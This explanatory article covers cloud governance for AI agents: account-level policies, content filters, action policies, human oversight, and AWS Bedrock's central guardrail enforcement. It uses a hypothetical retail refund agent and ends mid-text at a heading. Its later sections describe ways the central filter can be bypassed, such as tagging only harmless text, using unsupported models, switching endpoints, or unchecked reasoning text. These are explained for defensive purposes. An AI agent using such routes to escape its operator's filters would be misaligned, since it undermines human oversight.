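# Cloud governance for AI: guardrails, human oversight and who is responsible

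## What do cloud governance, guardrails and human oversight mean?

Cloud governance is the set of policies, account structures, permissions, checks and records an organisation uses to control what its teams do on the computing services it rents from a cloud provider. When the organisation runs artificial intelligence (AI) on those services, the same arrangements cover the AI, along with guardrails and human oversight. Guardrails are automated rules and filters that allow, block, change or flag something without a person deciding the case. Human oversight means that people watch the system and can step in. Vendors, regulators and researchers use all three terms loosely, especially "guardrail".

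### Renting computers, platforms and finished software

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a shared pool of networks, servers, storage and software that customers access over a network and whose use is metered. Customers can set up what they need without dealing with anyone at the provider. That convenience is also why companies need governance. An employee with the right login can create a database in a few minutes, at the company's expense and in any country the provider offers, and finance and security may never hear about it.

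IBM's *What is cloud governance?* calls the growth of unowned services "cloud sprawl" and describes governance as the "house rules" against it. These rules consist of policies, processes, controls and roles. In IBM's example, a healthcare company is moving patient records to the cloud. Its policy is a written rule that health data must be encrypted and closed to the public. The process is the routine for following that policy, such as checking every new set-up before it goes live. The control rejects an unencrypted database, and the roles determine who may open the live records.

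How much a customer has to govern depends on how much it rents. Mell and Grance distinguished three service models.

| Service model | What the customer controls | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) | Operating systems, storage and applications, and sometimes parts of the network such as firewalls | The physical machines and the software that shares them out |
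| Platform as a service (PaaS) | The applications it deploys, and possibly some settings of the environment that hosts them | All of the above, plus operating systems and storage |
| Software as a service (SaaS) | At most a few user settings | Everything else, down to the features of the application |

Web-based email is an example of software as a service (SaaS). A company that uses it has no email software to patch, but it has to patch the operating systems on any bare servers it rents.

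Cloud providers set out this split in a shared responsibility model, which lists the provider's duties and the customer's. In Microsoft's version, some duties pass to Microsoft when a customer moves from its own data centre to the cloud, and the service model determines how many. The customer always remains responsible for its data, its endpoints (the laptops and phones people connect with), its accounts, and decisions about who gets access to what. If an employee sends a confidential spreadsheet to a stranger from a hosted email account, the customer is responsible, even if Microsoft's buildings are secure.

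Companies usually get AI models through a managed model platform, a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry that offers models through an interface. The customer sends text or images to the model, gets output back and builds its own software around this exchange, but does not manage the machines the model runs on. Under NIST's 2011 scheme this comes closest to PaaS, though the fit is imperfect because the scheme has no place for the company that trained the model. Microsoft, for one, now publishes a separate responsibility model for AI.

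### A refund agent

In a hypothetical example, a retailer uses an AI agent to handle about 10,000 refund requests a day. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools such as databases or payment services. When a customer writes that a coat came in the wrong size, the agent looks up the order record and compares the request with the returns policy. If the request meets the policy, the agent calls the payment service to send the money.

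Five parties are involved. The platform provider is the cloud company that runs the managed model platform and the machines it runs on. The model developer trained the model. It may be the same company as the platform provider, but it is often another firm whose model the platform resells. The other three work for the retailer. The application team wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the order records and the payment service. The governance office sets the cloud rules that every team in the company must follow. The reviewers are customer-service staff who check, approve, correct or stop the agent's refunds.

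### How accounts inherit rules

The governance office enforces its rules through the way cloud providers arrange accounts. At Amazon Web Services, or AWS, an account is a container for servers, databases and other resources, with its own administrators and costs. A large company has many accounts, and the AWS Organizations service groups them into a tree. At the top is the root. Below it are organisational units, which are groups of accounts and can contain smaller groups, and at the bottom are the member accounts, where the work happens. The tree can be five levels deep, counting the root and the accounts. Microsoft's and Google's clouds have the same kind of top level, called the "root management group" and "root node" respectively, according to Cloudwards.

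The company uses one account, the management account, to create the organisation, add and remove other accounts, pay the whole bill and attach policies anywhere in the tree. At the retailer, the governance office holds this account. Below the root, the retailer has one unit each for shops, security and online sales. The online sales unit contains separate groups for live systems and tests. The refund agent runs in a member account in the live group.

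Accounts inherit some policies from the levels above them. According to AWS's *Understanding management policy inheritance*, a policy on the root applies to every unit and account, and a policy on a unit applies to all accounts beneath it, including those in smaller groups inside the unit. The governance office can therefore attach one policy to the root that requires every call to a model to pass through a particular filter, and that policy will also cover teams created later.

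Permissions work differently. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, a policy of this type grants nothing; it caps what the accounts below it can grant. An action goes through only if the account's own administrators have permitted it and every level above permits it as well:

effective permission = (granted in the account) ∩ (allowed by each unit above it) ∩ (allowed by the root)

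If the application team gives itself full administrator rights and then tries to use a service that the policy on the online sales unit does not list, the call fails. Leaving a service off the list has the same effect as forbidding it by name, and the team cannot change this from inside its own account.

AWS deliberately exempts the management account from these caps, its service control policies. Anyone who can log in there can do things the rest of the company cannot, so AWS advises customers to keep their working systems out of it. The refund agent should not run there. AWS also warns customers to test a cap on a few accounts before attaching it to the root, since a careless one can lock staff out of services they need.

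### Three things called a guardrail

The first guardrails in this field were configuration guardrails, which apply to how people set up cloud resources. On 24 June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, AWS (2019) announced the general release of Control Tower, a service that sets up a company's tree of accounts and includes ready-made guardrails. AWS's launch post defined guardrails as automated implementations of policy controls, and split them into preventive ones, which block an action, and detective ones, which raise an alert. One detective guardrail in AWS's documentation checks whether anyone on the internet can read the files in a company's storage, but the files stay exposed until someone acts on the finding. IBM describes stricter versions that either block the attempt to make the storage public and show an error message, or automatically close the storage and open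 a ticket. At the retailer, a configuration guardrail could restrict every team to a list of approved models.

AWS has since begun to replace the word "guardrail". Its Control Tower documentation now prefers "control" and treats the two terms as synonyms. AWS's *Controls*, however, defines a control as the means of reducing or detecting a problem and a guardrail as the technical implementation of that control. So even AWS, which did much to popularise "guardrail", does not use it consistently.

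Generative AI brought a second use. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails is a product that inspects what goes into a model and what comes out, and AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six safeguards in it. They cover:

- harmful material, in categories such as hate, violence and attempts to trick the model with a crafted prompt
- topics that the customer has ruled out
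- particular words or phrases
- sensitive information such as dates of birth
- answers that stray from the source documents or from the user's question
- answers that break a set of logical rules

AWS uses "content filter" only for its guardrail against harmful material, but the term also suits any guardrail that checks text or images going into or out of a model. In one AWS example, a call centre uses a model to summarise conversations, and a filter removes the callers' personal details. The retailer could use the same filter to remove an address or date of birth that a customer pastes into a refund request.

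A content filter is less exact than the check on public storage. A computer can look up whether a file is open to the internet, but whether a string of digits is somebody's social security number depends on context. AWS describes its detection of such information as probabilistic, so the filter will miss some cases and flag some harmless ones. Only simpler checks, such as a list of banned words, give definite answers like the older kind of rule.

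In the newest use, an action policy checks each tool call an agent makes against written rules before the call runs. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the full release of Amazon's version to 3 March 2026. A gateway outside the agent's own code allows or refuses each call. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* presents this separation as the main benefit, because the check works the same way however a team has built the agent and reduces the risk that someone bypasses the rules by manipulating the agent.

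In AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, the customer writes a rule that permits the refund tool when the amount is below $1,000. A request for $500 goes through and a request for $2,000 does not. The gateway refuses everything that no rule permits, so an agent with only this policy could issue refunds below $1,000 and do nothing else through that gateway. The same rule would suit the retailer, but it checks only the amount, so it would still allow an agent to pay $400 for a coat nobody returned.

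Content filters and action policies have started to overlap. Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reports that since June 2026 AWS's action policies can use its content filters, so one checkpoint can apply both an exact limit on the amount and an estimate about the wording. It still helps to check whether a "guardrail" in a vendor's brochure governs a setting, a piece of text or an action.

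### Human oversight

Somebody at the retailer chose the $1,000 limit, but that was hardly human oversight if nobody looked at the refunds afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 preprint by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, offers a working definition of human oversight of an AI system as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" in using the system for a specific task. It requires one or more people to monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and to intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law call for it.

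In that definition, "deliberate" means that the organisation has assigned people to the job and trained them for it, so a warehouse worker who happens to notice an odd refund doesn't count as oversight. Gaube and colleagues add that the work is often distributed, and they sort the activities into layers. For example, a reviewer may check single refunds while a specialist takes the borderline ones and developers look for patterns over several weeks.

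A person can intervene in an AI system by correcting one output, halting a process, passing a case to someone senior, or redesigning the system. In each case they need enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to change it. Control was missing in a British case from 2020. The exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower marks than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

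The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in a way close to Gaube and colleagues: at least one human operator monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The EDPS paper concentrates on real-time oversight, before a decision takes effect. It calls oversight "meaningful" if the person's involvement improves the decisions and is not just a formality, and "effective" if outcomes get measurably better, for instance because fewer people are harmed. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. On either definition, an organisation has to show what the person's involvement changed to demonstrate that its oversight is effective. The EDPS warns that simply adding a human does not guarantee better results.

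### In the loop and on the loop

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes people "in the loop" as an active part of the system's operating cycle, and people "on the loop" as supervisors who intervene only when necessary. In everyday use, a person in the loop decides each case.

The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines use "in the loop" and "on the loop" in a slightly different sense. *Human Agency and Oversight*, which reproduces the wording, defines "in the loop" as the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, and adds that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". "On the loop" includes intervening while engineers are designing the system as well as monitoring it once it runs. A reviewer who can stop any refund but rarely does could therefore count as "in the loop" under the Commission's definition, but would be "on the loop" in the everyday sense.

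With reviewers in the loop, the refund agent would have an approval gate, a point where it proposes a refund and waits for a reviewer to allow or refuse it. At 10,000 requests a day, a proposal would arrive about every nine seconds, day and night. With reviewers on the loop, the agent pays at once, and the reviewers watch the totals and open the cases that look odd. The retailer can also combine the two. IBM suggests letting an AI system block a suspicious login by itself but requiring human approval before it blocks a high-value transaction. Similarly, the retailer could let the agent settle a $40 refund alone and hold a $900 one for a reviewer.

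Neither phrase describes how carefully the person checks the system's output. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, deployed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision between custody and a rehabilitation programme, so they were formally in the loop for every suspect, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. When staff rely that heavily on a system, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is making the decisions by itself and to design the oversight accordingly.

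## What do cloud governance structures cover in an AI deployment?

Microsoft's *Govern overview* names seven categories of cloud governance: regulatory compliance, security, operations, cost, data, resource management and AI. The refund agent falls under all of them, since it reads customer data, spends money and runs on rented machines. Before it pays its first refund, the retailer's governance office has to settle ten areas: inventory and ownership, permitted models and regions, identity and permissions, data access, network limits, content filtering, logging, cost, testing before release, and incident response. Software enforces some of these, while others are covered only by a document that names the person responsible.

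### What exists and what teams may use

The governance office can't set rules for an agent it doesn't know about, so it starts with an inventory. Microsoft's *Governance and security for AI agents across the organization* tells companies to record every agent in one registry, with its owner, purpose, platform and access, and warns about unregistered "shadow" deployments. The refund agent's entry might name the head of online customer service as owner and list its connections to the order records and the payment service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents, as Observer reported in late 2026. Microsoft says a small company can keep the list by hand at first. It also advises companies to have the people who already run cloud governance, security and compliance manage agents, rather than create a separate hierarchy.

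Configuration guardrails limit which models and regions teams can use. Microsoft's *Govern Azure platform services (PaaS) for AI* recommends using Azure Policy, a service that checks cloud resources against written rules, to restrict which models teams can deploy. Regions matter because the law may require customer data to stay in a certain country or bloc, and one agent can use systems in several places. Microsoft tells customers to identify where each data source is, where the agent runs and where its output is stored. For example, the retailer's order records could be in Ireland while the agent's logs are in Virginia.

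A rule of this kind can list which resources comply and which don't. Microsoft suggests first running the rules in a mode that only observes, to learn what teams do, and blocking later. If the retailer blocked unlisted models on the first day, it might not find out that a legitimate system used one until a checkout page failed.

### What the agent can reach

Each agent should have its own identity in the company's login system, so that staff can trace a log entry to one agent. Companies control access through roles and permissions. For people who work with the agent, Microsoft recommends a read-only role by default, wider rights only for those doing development work, and administrator rights that expire. Sensitive changes, such as altering who can use a live model, need approval. These steps leave a record of who held which rights and when.

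Data access is harder, because the refund agent deals with the public. Microsoft says that public-facing agents must not access internal business data, and that an agent working on a user's behalf should inherit that user's permissions. Its example is a helpdesk agent that shows an employee only their own personnel record. Taken literally, the first rule would stop the refund agent from reading any order. The second is more useful to the retailer, because the agent can pass the customer's identity to the database, which then returns only that customer's orders.

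Teams commonly copy documents into a search index so that a model can look things up, but Microsoft warns that the copy may lose the originals' access restrictions. If the retailer indexed its notes on suspected fraudsters together with the returns policy, the agent could quote them to a customer. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal for governing AI across vendors, recommends that a record of each lookup include the query, the identity of the user or agent, the sources and their versions, and the reason for allowing, denying or redacting the result.

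Network limits are cruder, since they depend on where a connection comes from and where it goes. The retailer can put the model behind a private address that the open internet can't reach, and let the agent connect only to approved outside tools. InfoQ (2026) describes how Microsoft does this with a gateway between agents and their tools. The gateway restricts addresses, limits how often an agent can call a tool and keeps an audit log, and developers don't have to change the agent or the tool.

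### What passes through and what it costs

Content filters log what they block or mask. The governance office decides which filters every team must use and how strict they are.

Most of the other areas depend on logging. For approvals, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* specifies logging the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and the times when the system notified the reviewer and the reviewer answered. The two times could show, for example, that a reviewer approved a $900 refund four seconds after the notice arrived. AWS also calls for storing the full context before the notice goes out, including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences.

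That advice conflicts with privacy. A refund request may contain an address, a date of birth or an account of an illness. Microsoft tells its customers to avoid storing sensitive content in logs unless they need it, and to delete it on a schedule. The retailer could keep the order number, the decision and the reviewer's name for years, and delete the customer's message after a few months.

Teams limit costs with quotas for each model, caps on request and response length, and a gateway that slows or cuts off heavy users. They also tag each resource with a cost centre so that finance can see what every agent spends. Agents need these limits more than ordinary software does, because every pass adds to the bill when an agent keeps reasoning in a loop. AWS's *Conclusion* treats this as a basic difference from older cloud systems.

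These limits apply to computing, though, not refunds. If the agent granted all 10,000 daily requests at an average of $40, it would pay out $400,000 a day, and a fault that doubled every payment might not increase the cloud bill. The retailer needs a separate limit on payments.

### Before release and after a failure

Microsoft wants adversarial tests on every agent before release and after significant updates. Testers try to make the agent leak data or ignore its instructions. In an ordinary evaluation, the team runs the agent on a set of cases and scores the results. For the refund agent, the set could be several hundred past requests that experienced staff have already decided. According to InfoQ, teams can run such evaluations in Microsoft's Foundry before release and continue to monitor the agent in use.

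AWS's *Design principles* applies the rules for software changes to everything that shapes an agent's behaviour, including its prompts, tool lists, choice of model and policies. Each gets a version number, a colleague's review, tests, a gradual rollout and a way to restore the previous version. If someone at the retailer adds "be generous with late returns" to the agent's instructions, the change goes through the same steps as a change to the payment software. The record consists of the version history, the test results and the name of the person who approved the release.

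For incidents, Microsoft tells companies to decide in advance how to disable an agent quickly, whom to inform and how to preserve the logs, and to run drills if the agent supports critical work. The retailer's written plan has to name who can stop refunds at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and state what happens to customers whose requests are waiting. The preserved logs and the incident report then serve as the record of what happened.

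### The three providers compared

AWS publishes its advice in "lenses", supplements to its general guide to building cloud systems. *Appendix A* lists more than 130 practices for AI agents and rates each by the risk of leaving it out. The *Responsible AI Lens* (2025) covers AI applications more widely. AWS has labelled its older *Platform perspective* "for historical reference only", so a company that built its rules on AWS's earlier AI adoption framework should check them. Microsoft's guidance is part of its Cloud Adoption Framework. The Google Cloud entries below come from Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud unpacks governance challenges of AI agents*, an interview with Google vice-president Michael Gerstenhaber, and from Sure's comparison of vendors. A dash means neither source covers the area, though Google may well address it.

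| Area | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and ownership | Management of all agents as a portfolio; registry of approved tools | One registry with owner, purpose, platform and access | Registries for agents and tools |
| Models and regions | Choice of model by task and cost | Azure Policy limits models; regions must fit data-residency rules | – |
| Identity and permissions | Separate permissions for agents and people; regular access reviews | One identity per agent; read-only by default; temporary administrator rights | Agent identities and access policies |
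| Data access | Isolated agent memory; checks on what enters it | User's permissions carry over; public agents kept apart from internal data | Company-wide policy blocks unauthorised access |
| Network limits | Trust boundaries between agents; encrypted messages | Private addresses; approved outside tools only | Agent gateway |
| Content filtering | Bedrock Guardrails; checks on input and output | Azure AI Content Safety | Model Armor |
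| Logging | Traces, audit trails and approval records | Monitoring of agent activity; set retention periods | Traces of tool choices, permissions and the model's reasoning |
| Cost | Automatic cut-offs; costs tracked per agent | Quotas, tags and budget alerts | – |
| Testing before release | Expert validation; adversarial tests; staged rollout | Adversarial tests on every agent | – |
| Incident response | Emergency instructions; containment; rollback | Plan for disabling an agent; preserved logs; drills | Corrections fed into the agent's memory |
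| Human oversight | Three tiers: act alone, notify a person, wait for approval | Named person approves deployments; manual enforcement where rules need judgment | Managers or AI "judges" flag poor interactions |

The lists overlap a great deal. Microsoft is more specific about models and data, while AWS goes further on reviewers, although its ratings are odd. AWS rates the risk of leaving out human approval for critical decisions as high, but rates the risk as only medium for failing to manage reviewers' mental load, warn them about manipulation or use several reviewers for critical operations. A company that worked through the high-rated items first would appoint reviewers before it put these safeguards in place.

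Gerstenhaber's answer on retiring agents differs most from the others. He told Computer Weekly that a company may never need to decommission an agent, because people or AI judges can correct its memory while it runs. Sure lists memory without versions, expiry dates or rollback as a separate failure, since one wrong entry can spread errors for a long time. If a reviewer's mistaken correction taught the refund agent to reject every return without a box, the retailer would want to know when that entry was added and how to remove it.

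### Frameworks that name outcomes

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 as voluntary guidance, is one of three widely used frameworks from outside the cloud companies. It has four functions. *Govern* sets roles and policies, *map* identifies what a system is for and what could go wrong, *measure* tests for those risks, and *manage* deals with them. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* shows how the company applies these functions to its own products, with an impact assessment under *map*, tests for harmful or ungrounded answers under *measure*, and filters and staged rollouts under *manage*. On human oversight, NIST expects organisations to define who does what when people and AI share a task, and to assess and document their oversight processes, but it doesn't specify how many of a system's decisions, such as refunds, a person should check.

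ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, internal audits and improvements an organisation uses to run its AI. An outside auditor can certify a company against it. The standard treats human oversight as part of responsible use, and its guidance gives the example of reviewers with authority to override the system. In *AI Governance Framework Adoption in Cloud-Native AI Systems*, Koneru (2026), a security manager at the analytics company FICO, proposes using ISO/IEC 42001 as the overall structure and NIST's framework to find and treat particular risks. Under this proposal, a company first names owners from its AI, operations, security and legal teams, then maps the two documents onto each other and sets controls for every stage from data collection to live monitoring. Finally, it measures, for instance, how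 long it takes to notice that a model has drifted. None of these steps covers the people who review a system's decisions.

The AI Controls Matrix, published in 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, extends the alliance's older matrix for cloud security. It breaks AI security and governance into individual control objectives and divides them among cloud providers, model providers, application builders and customers. Human supervision is one of the governance controls. The retailer can use the matrix to ask suppliers what they do about each control.

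None of these documents can block a refund. Suppose the retailer adopts NIST's framework and writes a policy that a person must approve any refund above $500. Until somebody builds that rule into the payment tool, the agent can pay $900 without approval, even if the paperwork looks complete. Sure calls it "policy drift" when a company documents a limit that never reaches the running system. AWS tells readers not to use its lens on responsible AI as a compliance or assurance checklist, and calls its contents considerations that may not fit every case.

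Microsoft's process for governing AI, which follows NIST's framework, has companies automate enforcement where they can, rely on people where a policy needs judgment, and support both with training and periodic audits. Microsoft suggests reassessing high-risk systems every quarter and others once a year. Its table of sample risks pairs "inaccurate predictions" with a gateway product that tracks the model's metrics and a policy that requires human feedback. The gateway can count requests and errors, but someone has to inspect the coat to judge whether the agent was right to refuse a refund for it.

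### Other clouds, bought software and private chatbots

These controls apply to what runs in the retailer's own accounts or passes through its gateway. If the warehouse team builds an agent with another cloud provider, that agent belongs to a separate account hierarchy with its own identities and logs. If the retailer buys customer-service software with an AI assistant inside, the supplier runs the model and the governance office controls little beyond the logins. Microsoft says customers who buy AI this way still have to set usage policies, train staff and make sure people review the outputs. The retailer's cloud logs also won't show a reviewer pasting a customer's complaint into a chatbot on a private phone.

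Microsoft says a central control plane, a single place to identify, watch and stop agents, allows consistent governance whatever platform the agents run on, and it sells one called Agent 365. Madelein van der Hout, a senior analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that within AWS, a customer can give an agent an identity, restrict its access, apply policies to its actions and record what it does. Large companies, however, will have agents spread over several clouds and many software products, and will need to govern them as one environment. "I don't think the industry has fully solved that problem yet," she said.

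Sure proposes a shared governance layer that belongs to no single vendor. A company would have to assemble it from its existing cloud services, login systems, gateways and compliance tools, which is a lot of work for a retailer with a dozen agents. Even then, an inventory includes only what people register or scanning tools find.

Van der Hout also pointed out that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the environment in which agents run and the security controls, customers need an independent way to test whether those controls work. Gerstenhaber stresses that Google's Model Armor, for example, runs beyond the reach of the engineers who built the agent, which protects a company against its own developers. But it is still a Google product checking traffic on Google's platform. Microsoft recommends regular reviews by outside auditors or by staff who had no part in the project. The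 retailer can do some of this testing with little effort: call a forbidden model from each account, send the agent a made-up date of birth, request a refund above the limit, then check that the controls stopped each attempt and the log recorded it.

### A permitted refusal can still be unfair

Suppose the refund agent turns down customers who write in broken English more often than others with the same complaint. All the technical controls could still pass, because the agent uses an approved model in an approved region, reads only the right orders, stays within budget and logs every step.

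Fairness is one of the ten dimensions in AWS's lens on responsible AI, and Microsoft tells teams to check regularly that an agent treats all groups of users fairly. For that check, people have to choose the groups, compare refusal rates and decide how large a gap is acceptable. They may also need data that the retailer doesn't have, such as customers' ages or first languages, because the same Microsoft guidance limits agents to the data they need for their task, and a refund requires neither.

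The retailer decides earlier whether to let software refuse refunds at all. Microsoft has teams document each system's purpose and ask how it could treat people unequally, so the question is at least written down. A team can complete that document carefully and still choose a bad purpose, and the system would pass a configuration guardrail that checks the model and the region.

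## How does a central content filter reach every model call?

A content filter has to run every time an application calls a model, whereas enforcing a rule about approved models requires checking a setting only once. In Amazon Bedrock, the application team used to control whether the filter ran, because its software had to name a guardrail in each request. A request that named none went to the model unchecked. The governance office could require a filter in writing, but it relied on every developer to include it.

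On 3 April 2026, AWS removed that reliance (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). The governance office can now name one guardrail in a central policy, and Bedrock applies it to model calls from every account the policy covers. A Bedrock guardrail is a bundle of checks with its own settings. It could contain a filter for threats, a list of banned words and a filter that hides dates of birth.

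### Setting it up in the central account

The governance office starts by choosing the checks. It can enforce every kind that Bedrock Guardrails offers except Automated Reasoning, which checks against a set of logical rules. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a tutorial from the preview period, model calls fail if an enforced guardrail includes Automated Reasoning. AWS kept this exclusion in the final release. If the retailer wanted to use Automated Reasoning for a rule such as "no refund after 30 days unless the item is faulty", the application team would have to add that check to the agent itself.

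Someone in the governance office then creates the guardrail in the management account. The current rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* let the office delegate policy writing to another account, but the management account must own the guardrail. Each guardrail also belongs to one region, AWS's term for a geographical group of data centres. If the retailer's teams call models in Ireland and Virginia, the office needs two guardrails and has to keep their settings the same.

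Next, the office creates a numbered version of the guardrail. Staff can edit a guardrail's working draft, but a numbered version freezes the settings so that nobody in a member account can change them. The central policy has to refer to a numbered version. The freeze doesn't cover the AI models that do the checking. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that AWS updates these models from time to time and that customers get the updates automatically. A message that passed in May could fail in June under the same version, so AWS recommends that customers keep testing.

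The refund agent runs in a member account, so it needs permission to use a guardrail that belongs to the management account. The office attaches a policy to the guardrail so that accounts in the organisation can apply it, and administrators in the member accounts give the same permission to every role that calls a model. If either permission is missing, the model call fails with an "access denied" error, according to AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails*. The office can share the guardrail with the whole organisation or only some units, but not with another company, such as a contractor that builds software for the retailer in its own AWS account.

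Finally, the office switches on Bedrock policies in AWS Organizations, writes a policy, and attaches it to the root, an organizational unit or a single account. The policy is a short text file that gives the region, the guardrail and its version, and the models it covers. Accounts below that point inherit it. Administrators of a member account can see the guardrail in their own console. By default, AWS prevents anyone from deleting a guardrail while a policy enforces it.

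AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that a mistyped guardrail identifier in this file makes every Bedrock call fail across the accounts the policy covers. The refund agent receives about 417 requests an hour, so a mistake at the root at nine in the morning would leave some 1,250 customers waiting by noon and stop every other team's AI as well. As with permission caps, AWS advises a trial on a few accounts. After each change, customers should look up the "effective policy", the combined result of everything an account inherits. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* says a wrong identifier can also leave safeguards unenforced, so it is worth checking that the filter ran, and not only that the call succeeded. A test message is enough, because Bedrock includes the guardrail's findings in its response.

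### What happens during a call

Suppose a customer writes that a coat came in the wrong size and adds a threat against the retailer's staff. The refund agent passes the message to the model. Bedrock runs all the guardrail's checks on the text at once, which is faster than running them in sequence. If a check blocks the text, Bedrock discards the model's output and returns a message the retailer wrote in advance.

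If the input passes, the guardrail checks the model's answer too. Bedrock then returns the answer unchanged, masks sensitive details in it, or replaces it with the prepared message. The retailer always pays for the checks. It also pays for the model unless the guardrail blocks the input. It still pays for the model when the guardrail blocks the answer, because the model has already written it.

The refund agent may call the model several times for one customer: to understand the request, compare the order with the returns policy, and write the reply. Each call goes through the guardrail, but the payment doesn't, so it needs an action policy.

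Bedrock Guardrails does not check "reasoning content", the intermediate text that some models produce before they answer, according to AWS's overview. An application team that stores this text or shows it to customers needs another way to check it. Blocked text also appears in plain text in Bedrock's log of model calls if the AWS customer has turned that log on, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*. The retailer could therefore stop its agent from accepting messages that contain dates of birth and still collect the dates in a log that its engineers can open. AWS suggests turning the log off, but the retailer could instead delete these messages early, as it can in its other logs.

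### Checking all of the input or only part of it

An application can put tags around part of its input to tell Bedrock which text to check. The customer's message reaches the model together with the agent's instructions, extracts from the returns policy and earlier messages, and the application team may want to check only what the customer wrote. That saves money and prevents the filter from flagging the retailer's own instructions on how to deal with threats.

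Tagging also lets a team bypass the central filter by tagging one harmless sentence and leaving the rest unchecked. The governance office therefore decides whether tags count. Under the "comprehensive" setting, Bedrock ignores the tags and checks everything, while under "selective" it checks only the tagged text. AWS makes "comprehensive" the default and describes it as the safer choice for a company that doesn't want to rely on callers to tag the right content.

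Under "selective", if nobody has added any tags, Bedrock still checks the whole conversation but none of the system prompt, which contains the application team's standing instructions. AWS's sample policy uses "selective" for system prompts, so a company that copied it would leave untagged instructions unchecked. The preview tutorial, which used an older name for the setting, had a similar problem. AWS told administrators to ignore tags if they wanted to prevent a bypass, but its sample honoured them.

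### Three guardrails on one call

The central guardrail doesn't replace the others. An account's administrators can enforce a second one on all calls from their account, and the application team can name a third in its own requests. Bedrock applies all of them, and where two contain the same check, the stricter version wins. A text gets through only if every guardrail allows it:

allowed text = (allowed by the organisation) ∩ (allowed by the account) ∩ (allowed by the application)

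Restrictions combine the way permissions do in AWS Organizations. Each level can add restrictions, but none can remove a restriction set by another level. Suppose the governance office sets the violence filter to medium strength, the online sales account sets it to high, and the application team sets it to low. The refund agent's violence filter then runs at high strength. If the application team also blocks legal advice as a topic, that block applies too.

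AWS calls the result a "union" because a text is blocked if any of the guardrails blocks it, so their mistakes add up too. If each of the three guardrails wrongly blocked 2 per cent of harmless messages, the agent would wrongly block between 2 per cent, if they all blocked the same messages, and 6 per cent, if they never did. The combination also catches at least as much as the best single guardrail. Three copies of one classifier at similar settings would add few catches or mistakes to those of a single copy, whereas combining a word list with a classifier could add many of both.

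The company also pays for each enforced guardrail, and the checks count against the usage limits of the account that makes the call. If the governance office adds a check for the whole company, which it can do in an afternoon, the refund agent may hit a limit during the January returns season. AWS tells customers to compare the limits with their call volume before adding a check.

### Calls that the filter doesn't reach

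Some models can't be used with Bedrock Guardrails. They include most of Bedrock's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search it by meaning. They also include some speech, video and text models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A request that combines one of these models with a guardrail fails with the error "Guardrail is not supported with the chosen model".

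This matters to the retailer even if the agent runs on a supported model, because the agent may also use an embedding model to find the right passage in the returns policy. A central guardrail on all models would break that search. In the preview, AWS only warned customers about the error. The final version lets the governance office list models to include and exclude, and AWS's sample policy excludes two embedding models. If a model appears on both lists, Bedrock excludes it.

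Excluding an embedding model from the central filter matters little, because it doesn't write anything a customer will read. Excluding GPT 5.5 would leave the company with a text model that answers customers unfiltered. The governance office could use a configuration guardrail to keep such models off the approved list for public-facing agents. It would have to look up each model, because AWS warns customers not to guess from the type. AWS gives the example of the video model Pegasus, which supports guardrails in version 1.2 but not in version 1.5. AWS's general description also rules out image generators, while its list of models shows that those from Stability AI work.

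Whether the filter applies also depends on the endpoint, the address to which an application sends its requests. Bedrock has two endpoints, and guardrails work only on bedrock-runtime, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. AWS recommends bedrock-runtime for new applications, but the other endpoint, bedrock-mantle, offers ready-made tools such as web search, can run long jobs in the background, and hosts some models that bedrock-runtime doesn't. A developer could move an application to bedrock-mantle for any of these reasons and lose the filter.

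The retailer can close this gap with the account structure. AWS lists a separate permission for model requests through bedrock-mantle, so a service control policy that withholds it would keep every team on the endpoint with the filter. AWS names four operations on which guardrails work, but that endpoint now also accepts requests in three formats that suit software written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The governance office should send a test message in every format its teams use to check that the filter works.

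For models outside Bedrock, AWS offers an operation called ApplyGuardrail, which checks any text an application submits, without calling a model. The retailer could use it with GPT 5.5 or a model from another cloud provider. But the application team has to write the code that submits the text and acts on the result, so the company again relies on its developers.

### From a score to a decision

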